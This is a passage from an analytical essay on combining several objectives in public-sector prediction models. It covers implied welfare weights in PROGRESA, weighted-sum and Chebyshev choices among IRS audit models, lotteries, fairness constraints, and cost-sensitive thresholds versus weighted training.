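ΔSᵢ = ω(xᵢ) · [ Σⱼ βⱼ Δvᵢⱼ + α ].

Here Δvᵢⱼ is the estimated effect on outcome *j*, βⱼ is the weight on that outcome, and α, fixed at 1, is the value of making the payment whatever its effects. The welfare weight ω(xᵢ) is how much weight the policy gives to the welfare of a household of this type. The model treats the ranking as an imperfect attempt to sort households by ΔS. At each position, the chance that a household not yet placed comes next is proportional to exp(ΔSᵢ). The researchers search for the ω and β that make the observed ranking of 7,767 households most likely.

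Separating ω from β requires characteristics that change a household's gain but not how much officials care about it. The paper assumes that details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 meet this condition. The order of two households that differ only in such details then shows how officials value outcomes, while the order of two that would gain equally but differ in income shows how officials value people.

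The raw ranking favoured indigenous households, multiplying their implied priority by about 1.8. But once the researchers accounted for these households' larger gains, the implied welfare weight on an indigenous household was about 16% lower than on a similar non-indigenous one. Their 2022 draft, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, had put it 11.7% lower. The difference reverses if consumption enters the formula linearly or if the researchers use only eligibility instead of the full ranking. A safer conclusion is that much of the apparent favouritism reflects larger benefits.

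The ranking also implied extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households. About 55% of the programme's implied value came from the payment itself, 45% from higher consumption and less than 1% from health and schooling. The last share is surprisingly low for a programme that aimed to improve health and schooling, but the estimates for both are imprecise. Families also decide how to use the money, so in this model a weight near zero can mean that officials were content with parents' choices.

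Under a new formula in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households became slightly positive, and the extra weight on poor households shrank. Officials had intended to give older and smaller households higher priority.

Björkegren and colleagues also ran the calculation forwards, ranking households by other values while paying the same number of them.

| Ranking | Log consumption per person | School days missed per child | Sick days per young child |
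|---|---|---|---|
| Actual poverty score | 4.803 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Only consumption counts | 4.819 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling counts | 4.798 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health counts | 4.794 | 0.172 | 0.600 |
| Weights from a survey of residents | 4.817 | 0.162 | 0.634 |

Each single-outcome ranking does best on its own outcome and worse than the actual programme on at least one other. The schooling ranking would also give priority to households with higher incomes, even though the programme is meant to reduce poverty. The ranking based on residents' stated weights dominates the actual one on these three averages. But the averages count every household equally, while the programme gave more weight to the poor, so this result does not prove that the programme's ranking was a mistake.

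Implied weights can differ from officials' motives, because officials designed the score before anyone had measured the programme's effects and may have expected different ones. The method also assumes that unmeasured outcomes are worth nothing. If officials responded to signs of need that are missing from the data, their concern for needy people can appear in the results as concern about a particular outcome.

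### Would a better target be enough?

An agency could respond to these studies by looking for better targets. This is mostly the right answer for the hospital, where replacing cost with a mixture of cost and illness removed most of the measured bias. But illness is still only a proxy if the aim is to help the patients who would gain most from extra care. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which the people who gained most from a cash transfer were not always the poorest.

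Better measurement does not help an agency choose between aims. In the tax data, even oracles, which select people using the true amounts, picked very different people for credit over-claims than for total underreporting. A judge who could foresee every missed hearing would still have to decide how many nights in jail are justified to prevent one missed hearing. The alternative PROGRESA rankings all use the same estimated effects, so an agency with better estimates would still have to choose between the rankings.

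A single target could include everything if it measured the total social gain from helping each household, as ΔS does. An agency that knew ΔS could rank households by it. Research on policy learning takes this approach, which *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes as starting from a welfare criterion and using data to find the allocation rule that maximises it. But someone has to choose ω and β before there is a target to train on, because data on households and outcomes do not determine what those values ought to be.

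## Combining several objectives into one number

The PROGRESA study's formula for social gain is a weighted sum, the usual way to combine several objectives into one number. Varying the weights can reach every point on the Pareto front when an agency scores and selects individual cases, but may miss some points when it chooses among a few finished models.

### Two scores for each person

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study a decision-maker with two objectives, which they call profit and welfare. Profit can be any private return, such as revenue, and welfare can be any public benefit. Selecting a person brings a profit *p* and changes welfare by *w*, and either can be negative. For a weight α between 0 and 1, the decision-maker selects everyone for whom

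(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0.

The weight α ranges from 0, where only profit counts, to 1, where only welfare counts. Suppose a loan to one applicant would lose the lender 2 units and raise welfare by 3. The rule rejects this applicant if α is below 0.4 and accepts them otherwise.

Total profit and total welfare each add up separate contributions from each person. For a given α, the policy with the highest weighted sum of the two totals therefore includes everyone whose own weighted sum is positive and leaves out the rest. Raising α from 0 to 1 traces the Pareto front. An agency with a fixed selection budget would instead select the people with the highest weighted sums until the budget ran out.

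The proof that a weighted sum reaches the whole front relies on randomised policies, which give each person a probability of selection. Suppose one policy achieves profit P₁ and welfare W₁, and another achieves P₂ and W₂. An agency that uses policy 1 with probability λ and policy 2 otherwise can expect a profit of λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂ and welfare of λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂. By varying λ, it can reach any point on the straight line between the two results, so the front never dips below such a line and is therefore concave. Each point on a concave front is the best available for some ratio of weights, so a weighted sum can find it.

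In practice, the best policy rarely needs randomness, because an agency choosing among thousands of people can move along the Pareto front in tiny steps by adding or dropping one person at a time.

Concavity also means diminishing returns, as Rolf and colleagues found in data on 39,817 YouTube videos. They based profit on each video's view count and measured quality as 0.95 minus the estimated probability that the video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy that maximised engagement alone, giving up 0.1% of total engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. At α = 0.8, a further 0.3% gain in quality required giving up 5.2% of engagement.

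The size of these gains is uncertain because the quality scores are themselves predictions. Rolf and colleagues also checked the front on 541 hand-labelled videos and found a similar shape. However, the quality model had been trained on these same videos, so the test was easy.

### What prediction errors cost

An agency normally has only predictions of profit and welfare, p̂ and ŵ. Write U(π) for the weighted sum of profit and welfare per person under policy π. Let π* be the best policy for someone who knows the true values, and π̂ the policy that puts predictions into the same rule. Rolf and colleagues prove that

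U(π*) − U(π̂) ≤ (1 − α) E|p̂ − p| + α E|ŵ − w|.

The loss from relying on predictions is at most the average error in predicted profit times the weight on profit, plus the average error in predicted welfare times the weight on welfare. This holds because an error changes a decision only when it pushes someone's combined score across zero. The true score's distance from zero is then smaller than the error, so the wrong decision loses no more than the size of the error.

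Welfare is often harder to predict than profit. If profit predictions are off by 1 unit on average and welfare predictions by 4, the loss per person is at most 1.3 when α is 0.1 and at most 3.7 when α is 0.9. The bound only covers errors in predicting the chosen target, not the harm from choosing a bad proxy, such as using cost to measure illness.

One experiment combined predicted profit and predicted welfare into a single score to choose which of 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish, to harvest. Profit depended on meat and shell, and welfare rose with age because taking older animals is more sustainable. The models had to predict both from sex, size and total weight. With only 33 training samples, the combined scores still gave a useful range of trade-offs. With 16, the welfare predictions were so bad that putting any weight on them reduced welfare.

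This was possible partly because the more profitable animals also tended to be older. A fairly accurate profit score can then be a better guide to welfare than a very noisy welfare score. Rolf and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation where the welfare score was four times as noisy as the profit score. An agency with a weak measure of some public aim should therefore test on held-out cases whether giving that measure more weight serves the aim.

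### Fairness constraints as hidden weights

A fairness constraint can have the same effect as an implicit set of welfare weights. Rolf and colleagues show this for a lender that maximises profit but has to approve two groups at the same rate. The lender's best policy is to set a separate minimum expected profit for each group, below zero for the disadvantaged group and above zero for the advantaged group.

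The weighted rule selects someone when p ≥ −αw/(1 − α). It makes exactly the same decisions as the constrained lender if everyone in group *j* has the welfare value

wⱼ = −((1 − α)/α) tⱼ.

In the paper's lending example, a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4, so a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Suppose that equal approval rates require a cutoff of 70% for group A and 82% for group B. The expected profit on a loan at the cutoff is then −0.5 units for group A and 0.1 units for group B. If α is one half, the lender behaves as if each loan to group A did 0.5 units of public good and each loan to group B did 0.1 units of public harm.

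If the law allows some difference in approval rates, a smaller permitted difference corresponds to a larger α. The implied weights also depend on how credit scores are distributed in each group, so the same law can imply different weights in another city or year. Officials who would never agree to an explicit weight for each group may be setting these weights implicitly.

Lawmakers who require equal rates don't necessarily believe in those weights. They may think that people have a right to equal treatment whatever it does to total welfare. The weights are not unique, since Rolf and colleagues give two different sets that produce identical decisions. The result assumes that the constraint applies to final decisions, so it doesn't cover the constrained models in the tax study.

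Translating a constraint into weights shows whom it affects. Rolf and colleagues did this for a constraint requiring equal approval rates, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, and found that only people within a limited range of the break-even point had a nonzero weight. The constraint therefore does nothing for someone far below that range, however much a loan would help them.

### A model that no weights select

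The conditions for a concave front do not hold when an agency must choose one finished model from a short list. Three of the tax-audit models from the study by Black and colleagues illustrate this.

| Model | Revenue ($ billion) | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting classifier | 4.05 | 4.2% |
| LDA | 6.07 | 12.8% |
| Gradient boosting regression | 10.20 | 20.0% |

None of the three dominates another. Suppose the IRS picks the model with the highest value of revenue minus *k* times the no-change rate, where *k* is in billions of dollars per percentage point. LDA beats the classifier only if

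6.07 − 12.8k > 4.05 − 4.2k, which means k < 0.235.

It beats the regression only if

6.07 − 12.8k > 10.20 − 20.0k, which means k > 0.574.

No value of *k* meets both conditions, so no weighted sum ever selects LDA.

*k* is easier to interpret as a price per fruitless audit. One percentage point of the 1,125,000 audits is 11,250 audits, so the switch from the regression to the classifier at *k* = 0.389 occurs at a price of about $34,600. If officials gradually raised the price from $30,000 to $40,000, the no-change rate would suddenly drop from 20% to 4.2% and revenue would fall by $6.15 billion. No choice of weights would produce a result in between.

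*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out the standard theorems on weighted sums. An option that is best under all-positive weights is always on the Pareto front. The reverse, that every option on the front is best under some set of weights, is guaranteed only under a convexity condition, which rules out gaps like the one around LDA. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls points on the front "supported" if they are best under some weighted sum and "unsupported" otherwise.

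A weighted sum can miss compromises between objectives even when there are many options. *SURF* (2026) reports a test on two continuous, non-convex fronts in which evenly spaced weights found only the two endpoints of each front.

### Drawing lots between models

The gap around LDA closes if the IRS may choose between lists at random. If it uses the boosted regression's list with probability *q* and the boosted classifier's list otherwise, expected revenue in billions of dollars is 4.05 + 6.15*q*, which equals LDA's 6.07 when *q* is about 0.33. The expected no-change rate is then 4.2 + 15.8*q* percent, or about 9.4%, compared with 12.8% for LDA. The rates can be averaged this way because every list has the same number of audits. On average, choosing at random would raise as much money as LDA with about 38,000 fewer no-change audits.

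An even lottery would beat LDA on both objectives, with expected revenue of $7.13 billion and a no-change rate of 12.1%. It would also do better on vertical equity as measured by overlap with the oracle's audits, at 11% against LDA's 9%. LDA might still be preferable because it costs the IRS less in examiners' time, $210 million against about $290 million for the even lottery.

If the agency drew lots once a year with *q* at 0.33, revenue would be $4.05 billion in about two years out of three and $10.20 billion in the others. The burden would also shift between income groups, since the classifier concentrates on the middle of the income range and the regression on the top. Drawing separately for each return would avoid these swings. The IRS would audit every return that appeared on both lists, a third of those only on the regression's list and two-thirds of those only on the classifier's.

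Whether a public agency may select people by chance is partly an ethical question. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that agencies and firms should sometimes allocate scarce goods by chance, partly because this reduces systemic exclusion. But it warns against lotteries in some settings, such as criminal justice, where they would wrong the people affected. The argument for lotteries applies only partly to tax audits, which are burdens rather than scarce goods but are not punishments.

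*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reviews objections to making a classifier fairer by randomising some people's results. One objection is that this wastes accuracy, which isn't true here because the lottery has a lower expected no-change rate than LDA for the same revenue. Another is that the people who get a random result are chosen by bad luck, not because their cases are the most uncertain. This objection does apply, since two taxpayers with equally suspicious returns could be treated differently because of a draw, and that would be hard to explain to the one under audit.

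The IRS's *Fairness and Integrity in Enforcement Selection* (2016), a policy statement, tells employees to use professional judgement and not personal opinion. Later interim IRS guidance covers how staff should document why they selected a return and who approved the decision. A lottery with fixed odds keeps personal opinion out, and the return's score could supply a documented reason, but a random draw may not count as professional judgement about a particular return. The IRS already selects returns at random for research audits, but those audits need a random sample to measure noncompliance across the population, whereas audits meant to raise revenue do not.

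The agency may be able to get most of the benefit without drawing lots. Following Rolf and colleagues, it could use the two models' predictions to score each return as the predicted underpayment minus a fixed price times the predicted chance that an audit finds nothing. It would then audit the returns with the highest scores. If both predictions are well calibrated, this does at least as well as the lottery on the weighted sum at that price. The table of audit models doesn't include this combination, so the size of the gain is unknown.

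### Caps, worst shortfalls and priorities

If the IRS can neither draw lots nor combine the scores, LDA is a reasonable compromise, and several other rules can lead to it. The simplest is to cap one of the objectives, which turns it into a constraint. Suppose officials want the most revenue with a no-change rate of at most 15%. Both regressions exceed the cap, and LDA raises the most revenue of the remaining models.

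Any cap from 12.8% to just under 20% leads to the same choice. At 20% the choice switches to the boosted regression, and revenue rises by $4.13 billion, or about two-thirds. Officials who set the cap at 15% before seeing the options would not know how much more revenue a 20% cap could raise.

The Chebyshev rule measures how far each model falls short of the best value on each objective and selects the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. Because dollars and percentage points are not comparable, the rule divides each shortfall by the range of that objective before comparing them. Across the five models on the front, the range is $7.17 billion for revenue and 19.8 points for the no-change rate.

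| Model | Revenue shortfall | No-change shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest classifier | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient boosting classifier | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| LDA | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gradient boosting regression | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Random forest regression | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LDA wins because it does not fall far short on either objective. The rule can also multiply each shortfall by a weight before comparing them. If the two weights add up to 1, LDA wins whenever the weight on revenue is between about 0.35 and 0.59. *SURF* reports that the Chebyshev rule found 16 distinct points on each front in the test where weighted sums found only the endpoints.

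The rule's weakness is that its scale depends on which models are compared. Suppose somebody adds a sixth model that raises $10.23 billion with a no-change rate of 35%. Few officials would want it, since it raises only $10 million more than the random forest regression. But adding it would widen the range of no-change rates, which would reduce the boosted regression's worst shortfall to 0.52 and make the boosted regression the winner. Officials can prevent this by fixing the scale before they see the candidates.

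Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues, in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* (2020), apply a similar idea during training. They point out that people often don't know their own weights, change their minds about them or disagree with colleagues, so their method trains a model to do as well as possible under the least favourable weights. When any weights are allowed, this means minimising the largest of the losses, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. This protects every objective from severe neglect, but it can sacrifice a large gain on one objective for a tiny gain on whichever is doing worst.

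A strict priority (lexicographic) order ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, argues that people find it much easier to say which objective comes first than to defend weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The method normally needs a tolerance, so that negligible differences count as ties. In one of his examples, accuracy comes first with a tolerance of 0.01, so a classifier with accuracy 0.69 and fairness 0.85 beats one with accuracy 0.70 and fairness 0.80.

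Freitas suggests tolerances of around 1% to 5% of an objective's range. If revenue comes first, any of these tolerances selects the boosted regression, because the two regressions tie on revenue and it has the lower no-change rate. If the no-change rate comes first, a 1% tolerance selects the random forest classifier and a 5% tolerance selects the boosted classifier. With revenue first, LDA is selected only if officials treat a difference of at least $4.15 billion as a tie, which defeats the purpose of putting revenue first. A priority order is useful when one objective matters far more than the others, but it is a poor way to look for a compromise.

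In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the Chebyshev rule to balance two kinds of fairness. Action fairness means that similar people in different groups get the same decision, and outcome fairness means that they end up equally well off. A training programme could admit men and women at equal rates and still help one group much more than the other.

The method measures unfairness in actions, Δ₁, and in outcomes, Δ₂, and looks for policies that minimise

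max{αΔ₁, (1 − α)Δ₂}.

Because only the larger term counts, a dominated policy can tie with a better one. The method breaks such ties by choosing the policy with the smallest Δ₁ + Δ₂. It repeats the search for a range of values of α and selects the policy with the highest expected reward from those it finds.

Bian and colleagues used two datasets to compare this with a weighted-sum version and a policy that maximised reward alone. The first dataset covered 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance customers, whom the policy had to label as high or low risk. The second covered 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme limited to 179 places, where the reward was the chance of working in a start-up afterwards. Gender was the sensitive characteristic in both.

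| Data | Method | Expected reward | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Reward only | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Insurance | Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Insurance | Chebyshev | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Training | Reward only | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Training | Weighted sum | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Training | Chebyshev | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In both datasets, the Chebyshev policy greatly reduced unfairness compared with maximising reward alone, with a modest loss of reward. The case for preferring it to a weighted sum is weaker. On the insurance data, it was fairer than the weighted sum in outcomes but slightly less fair in actions. Those data are also partly synthetic, because the researchers had to generate the premiums with their own formula, which included a surcharge based on gender.

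On the training data, the Chebyshev policy was fairer than the weighted-sum policy on both measures for the same reward. But the sample is small, and the advantage almost disappeared when fairness was defined by how the programme would have treated the same applicant had they been of the other gender. Under that definition, action unfairness was 0.10 for the weighted-sum policy and 0.09 for the Chebyshev policy, and the two tied on outcomes and reward.

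## The case for training on one loss and weighing costs afterwards

An agency may not need to combine objectives during training. If a model's scores are calibrated and its users disagree only about how serious each kind of mistake is, the agency can train on an ordinary loss function and weight the mistakes afterwards. This is a serious objection to the claim that optimising one number hides a policy choice, because officials would make the choice openly when they set the weights.

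### One model for every cost ratio

Suppose a housing office has to decide whether to inspect a building that has a serious violation with probability *p*. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, here a wasted visit, and c_FN the cost of a miss. Inspecting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, because the visit is wasted only if there is no violation. Staying away has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Inspecting is at least as good when

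(1 − p) c_FP ≤ p c_FN, which means p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is nine times as costly as a wasted visit, the threshold for inspection is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. With a wasted visit as the unit of cost, a building with a probability of 0.15 costs 0.85 on average to inspect and 1.35 to ignore, so the office should inspect it. At a probability of 0.08, the costs are 0.92 and 0.72, so the office should not inspect it. If a new director thinks a miss is only four times as costly, the threshold rises to 0.2 and nobody has to retrain the model.

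*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that the rule depends on calibration. If every score is twice the true probability, a building at the 0.1 threshold has a 5% chance of a violation, and the office is acting as if a miss were 19 times as costly as a wasted visit. Scores that are calibrated across the whole city can still be miscalibrated within districts. If buildings scored 0.1 have violations 5% of the time in one district and 15% in another, the same threshold implies a cost ratio of 19 in the first and about 5.7 in the second.

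An omnipredictor is a model that can serve many loss functions. After a simple conversion into decisions, its predictions do about as well on every loss in a large family as the best rule from some comparison class. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* that earlier researchers obtained this property from multicalibration, which means calibration within many subgroups as well as overall.

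Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove that an omnipredictor doesn't have to be calibrated, or even right on average. Moving a prediction closer to the true probability never makes the decision worse, so someone could correct only the predictions that are too low and leave the others too high. The decisions would still be good, but the model would overestimate the number of violations. A stronger guarantee, under which the predictions can also be used to forecast the loss from those decisions, does require a form of calibration. An office that has to plan for wasted visits and missed violations needs this stronger guarantee.

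### Putting the costs into training

Engineers often put the costs into the loss function instead, for example by multiplying the penalty on missed cases by nine. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether this helps. They trained image classifiers in two ways. "Weighted training" gave one class 99 times the weight of any other class in the log loss. "Ex post weighting" trained the same model on the ordinary log loss and adjusted its probabilities afterwards. If *q_y* is the predicted probability of class *y* and *w_y* its weight, the adjusted probability is

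p_y = w_y q_y / Σⱼ wⱼ qⱼ.

With two classes and a weight of 99, this adjustment turns a probability of 0.01 into 0.5. Picking the more likely class afterwards is therefore the same as applying the threshold rule, which sets the threshold at 1/100 for this cost ratio.

The first application used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or no finding. The researchers trained a 121-layer neural network on 70% of the images and tested it on 20%. They put the extra weight on four diseases in turn, and in a fifth experiment weighted every class in inverse proportion to its frequency. The second application used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer, which splits each image into patches, and put the extra weight on the hardest class in each collection, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

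The table shows the best result on the test images from each run, averaged over five runs. Classification utility counts correct classifications using the same weights, so higher is better.

| Extra weight on | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
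| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rarer classes | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower weighted loss in all seven experiments, even though weighted training minimises exactly that loss. In every experiment except infiltration, the worst run of ex post weighting beat the best run of weighted training. Final decisions improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration. The gains depend on the ex post adjustment, since ordinary training without it did worse than weighted training in the pneumonia experiment.

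Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks, learning how likely each class is and choosing what to predict. The weighted loss leads to the right prediction given what the model has learned, but it can weaken what they call the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 0.92 when the true probability is 0.1 and 0.99 when it is 0.5. Telling these cases apart barely changes the prediction, so it does little to reduce the loss that training minimises.

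For example, suppose patients in a group have an average 30% chance of illness, and a model could learn that half of them have a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance. Learning this would cut the ordinary log loss by about 17% but the weighted loss by only about 11%.

This explanation fits pneumonia less well. Only 0.3% of the training images showed it, and the paper acknowledges that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities. If a group with a 0.3% chance of pneumonia splits into halves with chances of 0.1% and 0.5%, learning this difference cuts the weighted loss by about 8% and the ordinary loss by about 4%. Noise may be a simpler explanation, because the training set had only about 200 pneumonia images and weighted training relies heavily on them, but the experiments do not show which explanation is right.

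The benefit may also be small for public agencies, because many of their models make yes-or-no predictions. Three of the same researchers found small effects in earlier work on a prediction of this type, whether an X-ray showed pneumonia.

Still, other evidence supports leaving the training loss alone. Developers often rebalance their data by duplicating rare cases or dropping common ones, which has much the same effect as weighting the loss. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tried three ways of doing this on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None improved the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and all three made the predicted probabilities less accurate, raising the average squared gap between prediction and outcome by 0.029 to 0.080. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that calibration got steadily worse as developers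 oversampled the rare class more heavily.

### A fixed number of visits

The cost ratio matters much less when the selection budget is fixed. The expected benefit of a visit, compared with staying away, is

p c_FN − (1 − p) c_FP = p (c_FN + c_FP) − c_FP.

This rises with *p* whatever the two costs are, so the buildings stay in the same order at every cost ratio. Suppose 180 buildings have a probability above 0.1, the threshold when a miss costs nine times as much as a wasted visit, and 400 have one above 0.05, the threshold when it costs 19 times as much. An office with 100 inspections should visit the same 100 buildings in either case. The ratio changes the list only if fewer than 100 buildings reach the threshold, in which case the office should stop early. The office can also use the ratio to support a request for more money, since at a ratio of nine, 80 buildings worth visiting would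 be left out.

This is convenient for officials who can't agree on a ratio, but it also means they can't use the ratio to change who is selected. In the IRS data, the number of audits was fixed, and no weighting of missed errors against fruitless audits would have shifted the random forest classifier's selections towards larger errors.

When there is a budget, one person's probability is also not enough to determine the decision about that person. Hu and colleagues point out that a rule that considers each person separately cannot generally stay within a budget, even if it uses the true probabilities. Whether the budget allows a visit to one more building depends on how many others qualify.

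### When the harm differs between cases

The threshold rule so far assumes that every missed violation does the same harm. Suppose one building has a 0.6 probability of a violation that would do 1 unit of harm, and another has a 0.3 probability of a violation that would do 5 units. The expected harm is 0.6 in the first building and 1.5 in the second, so an office with one inspection left should visit the second, even though the first ranks higher by probability.

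*First-See-Then-Design* generalises the rule so that the threshold depends on the features of the case. If a wasted visit counts as a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.5 for the building with a harm of 1 and about 0.17 for the one with a harm of 5. Both buildings are worth a visit, but the office cannot work that out, or rank them, from probabilities alone.

A bank deciding whether to investigate a payment already knows how much it would lose by missing a fraud, because the loss is the amount of the payment. A housing office may know how many tenants a building has but not how dangerous an undiscovered fault is, and a tax office doesn't know the size of an error before the audit. Both offices have to predict the harm as well as the chance that it occurs.

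Someone who favours ordinary losses could reply that the agency should train a second model to predict harm and multiply the two predictions. This is a good reply, and the evidence for putting harm into the training loss instead is weak. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave every case its own cost and compared several training methods that used them. None consistently beat ordinary training. Weighting each case by its cost reduced the costs of errors by 14.5% for spotting injured turkeys in photographs, but increased them by 6.6% for telling wild plants from cultivated ones. It made almost no difference for toxic comments or high blood pressure. The largest gain, 20%, came on artificial data in which the costs were easy to predict from the inputs.

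The costs were more useful for judging the models. One classifier got 5.3% of comments wrong, but those comments carried only 1.8% of the total cost. However, Kang and Mussmann based the costs on how strongly human labellers agreed, so mistakes on ambiguous comments were assigned low costs. A public agency cannot assume that mistakes on ambiguous cases matter less, because a family whose eligibility for aid is hard to judge may need the money as much as one whose case is clear.

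A second model therefore solves the technical problem, but only for harms that somebody has chosen to measure. If the office records repair costs but not injuries, its ranking will place expensive faults above dangerous ones, even if both models are well calibrated.

### Aims that depend on the whole list

Some aims, such as equal coverage of two districts, cannot be written as a cost for each person, because the value of one more visit depends on which visits are already on the list.

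Hu and colleagues show that much of the objection still holds here. They prove that one set of predictions can serve many combinations of losses and constraints that officials choose later, including budgets, equal selection rates and equal selection rates among true cases. To turn the predictions into decisions, the agency treats them as the true probabilities and solves the chosen optimisation problem for the whole population at once. However, the developers have to know the groups in advance, because the predictions must meet accuracy or calibration conditions within each one.

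Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study decisions with two objectives, the decision-maker's average utility and a fairness score calculated from the average benefit to each group. They prove that every Pareto-optimal rule applies a threshold to the probabilities in each group, although the threshold may differ between groups. The result holds whether developers deal with fairness before, during or after training. This again favours the objection, because the model only has to supply good probabilities.

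However, the best rule sometimes selects the people *below* the threshold. Let v₁₁ and v₁₀ be the benefit to a selected person when the outcome is 1 or 0, and v₀₁ and v₀₀ the same for someone who is not selected. Being selected changes a person's expected benefit by

b(p) = p (v₁₁ − v₀₁) + (1 − p)(v₁₀ − v₀₀).

When fairness depends on the average benefit to everyone in a group, and *b* has the same sign for every probability from 0 to 1, Pareto-optimal rules always select the people above the threshold. This holds when the fairness score counts only how many people are selected from each group. If *b* changes sign, selecting people with lower probabilities can be Pareto-optimal.

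The paper's example uses values that could describe a treatment with severe side effects. Treating a sick person is worth 1 to the decision-maker, and treating a healthy person is worth −0.5. Without a fairness objective, the decision-maker should treat everyone whose probability of being sick is at least one third. The patient gains 1 from treatment if sick and loses 1 if healthy, so the expected benefit to a patient with probability p of being sick is b(p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. The fairness objective is to minimise the gap in average benefit between two groups. In a simulated population, the part of the Pareto front with gaps below 0.18 consisted mostly of rules that treat the patients most likely to be sick in one group and those *least* likely to be sick in the other.

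The reason is that lowering the better-off group's benefit also narrows the gap. At first, the decision-maker loses least by treating more people in that group who are probably healthy. Treating two patients with a 0.3 probability of being ill lowers the group's benefit by 0.8, and the decision-maker loses only 0.1. By the time the gap is down to about 0.18, however, the best rule already treats everyone in that group. The only way to lower its benefit further is to refuse treatment to people who would gain from it, and the decision-maker loses least by refusing those who need it most. Refusing one patient with a probability of 0.9 lowers the group's benefit by 0.8, and the decision-maker loses 0.85. Refusing four patients with a probability of 0.6 lowers it by the same amount, but the decision-maker loses 1.6.

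No hospital should do this, even though the rule is Pareto-optimal. The problem is the fairness score, which improves when one group is harmed. The theorem also covers a score equal to the worse-off group's benefit, and that score would not improve when the better-off group lost treatment.

The theorem has other limits. It allows only one fairness score and assumes no cap on the number of people selected. It also assumes that everyone in a group with the same outcome gains or loses the same amount from a decision, so it does not cover the two buildings with different harms.

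### Measuring predictions or consequences

*First-See-Then-Design* weighs costs after training. It trains a classifier on the ordinary log loss, freezes it and then compares decision rules. But it shows that the resulting Pareto front depends on whether the objectives measure predictions or their consequences.

One of its examples uses 1,000 German credit applications. The objectives on the first front were accuracy and the gap between men's and women's approval rates among creditworthy applicants. On the second, they were the lender's expected profit and fairness in how much applicants benefited. Applicants gained 10 from a loan they repaid, lost 5 from one they defaulted on, and lost 1 if they were rejected but would have repaid.

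When the researchers evaluated the rules from the accuracy front on profit and benefits, those rules covered only a small and often dominated part of what was possible. This is unsurprising, because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which fixes the cost ratio at 1 and the best threshold at 0.5, however much a default costs the lender. A housing office that wants a threshold of 0.1 could have the same problem if it drew its front using accuracy.

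The lender's utility also depended on how fairness was defined. With separate thresholds for men and women, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility when fairness meant raising the benefit of the worse-off group, but less than 75% when it meant removing the gap in benefits entirely.

*First-See-Then-Design* also found that adding randomness near the threshold could improve the front, most often when fairness meant a smaller gap. Wilms and Heitz's Pareto-optimal rules need no randomness. The two results seem to conflict, probably because *First-See-Then-Design* compared only rules that approve people above a threshold. For these applicants, b(p) = 16p − 5, which changes sign at about 0.31, so rules that approve people below a threshold could also be on the front. Random approvals may partly substitute for those missing rules. Randomness can also improve a single rule for both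 groups, because the theorem assumes that each group can have its own threshold.

The credit results are better as an illustration than as an estimate. The researchers took the applicants' gains and losses from earlier work rather than measuring them. The classifier was right on 98% of its training cases but only 72% of the test cases, so the training scores the researchers used to choose the rules were probably overconfident. For a single rule applied to both men and women, the advantage of randomness almost disappeared on the test data.

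## Searching model configurations for a Pareto front

Black and colleagues trained nine tax-audit models, and five of them were on the Pareto front for revenue and the no-change rate. That front depends on the models they tried, so a wider search might have found models that dominate some of those five.

### What a search varies

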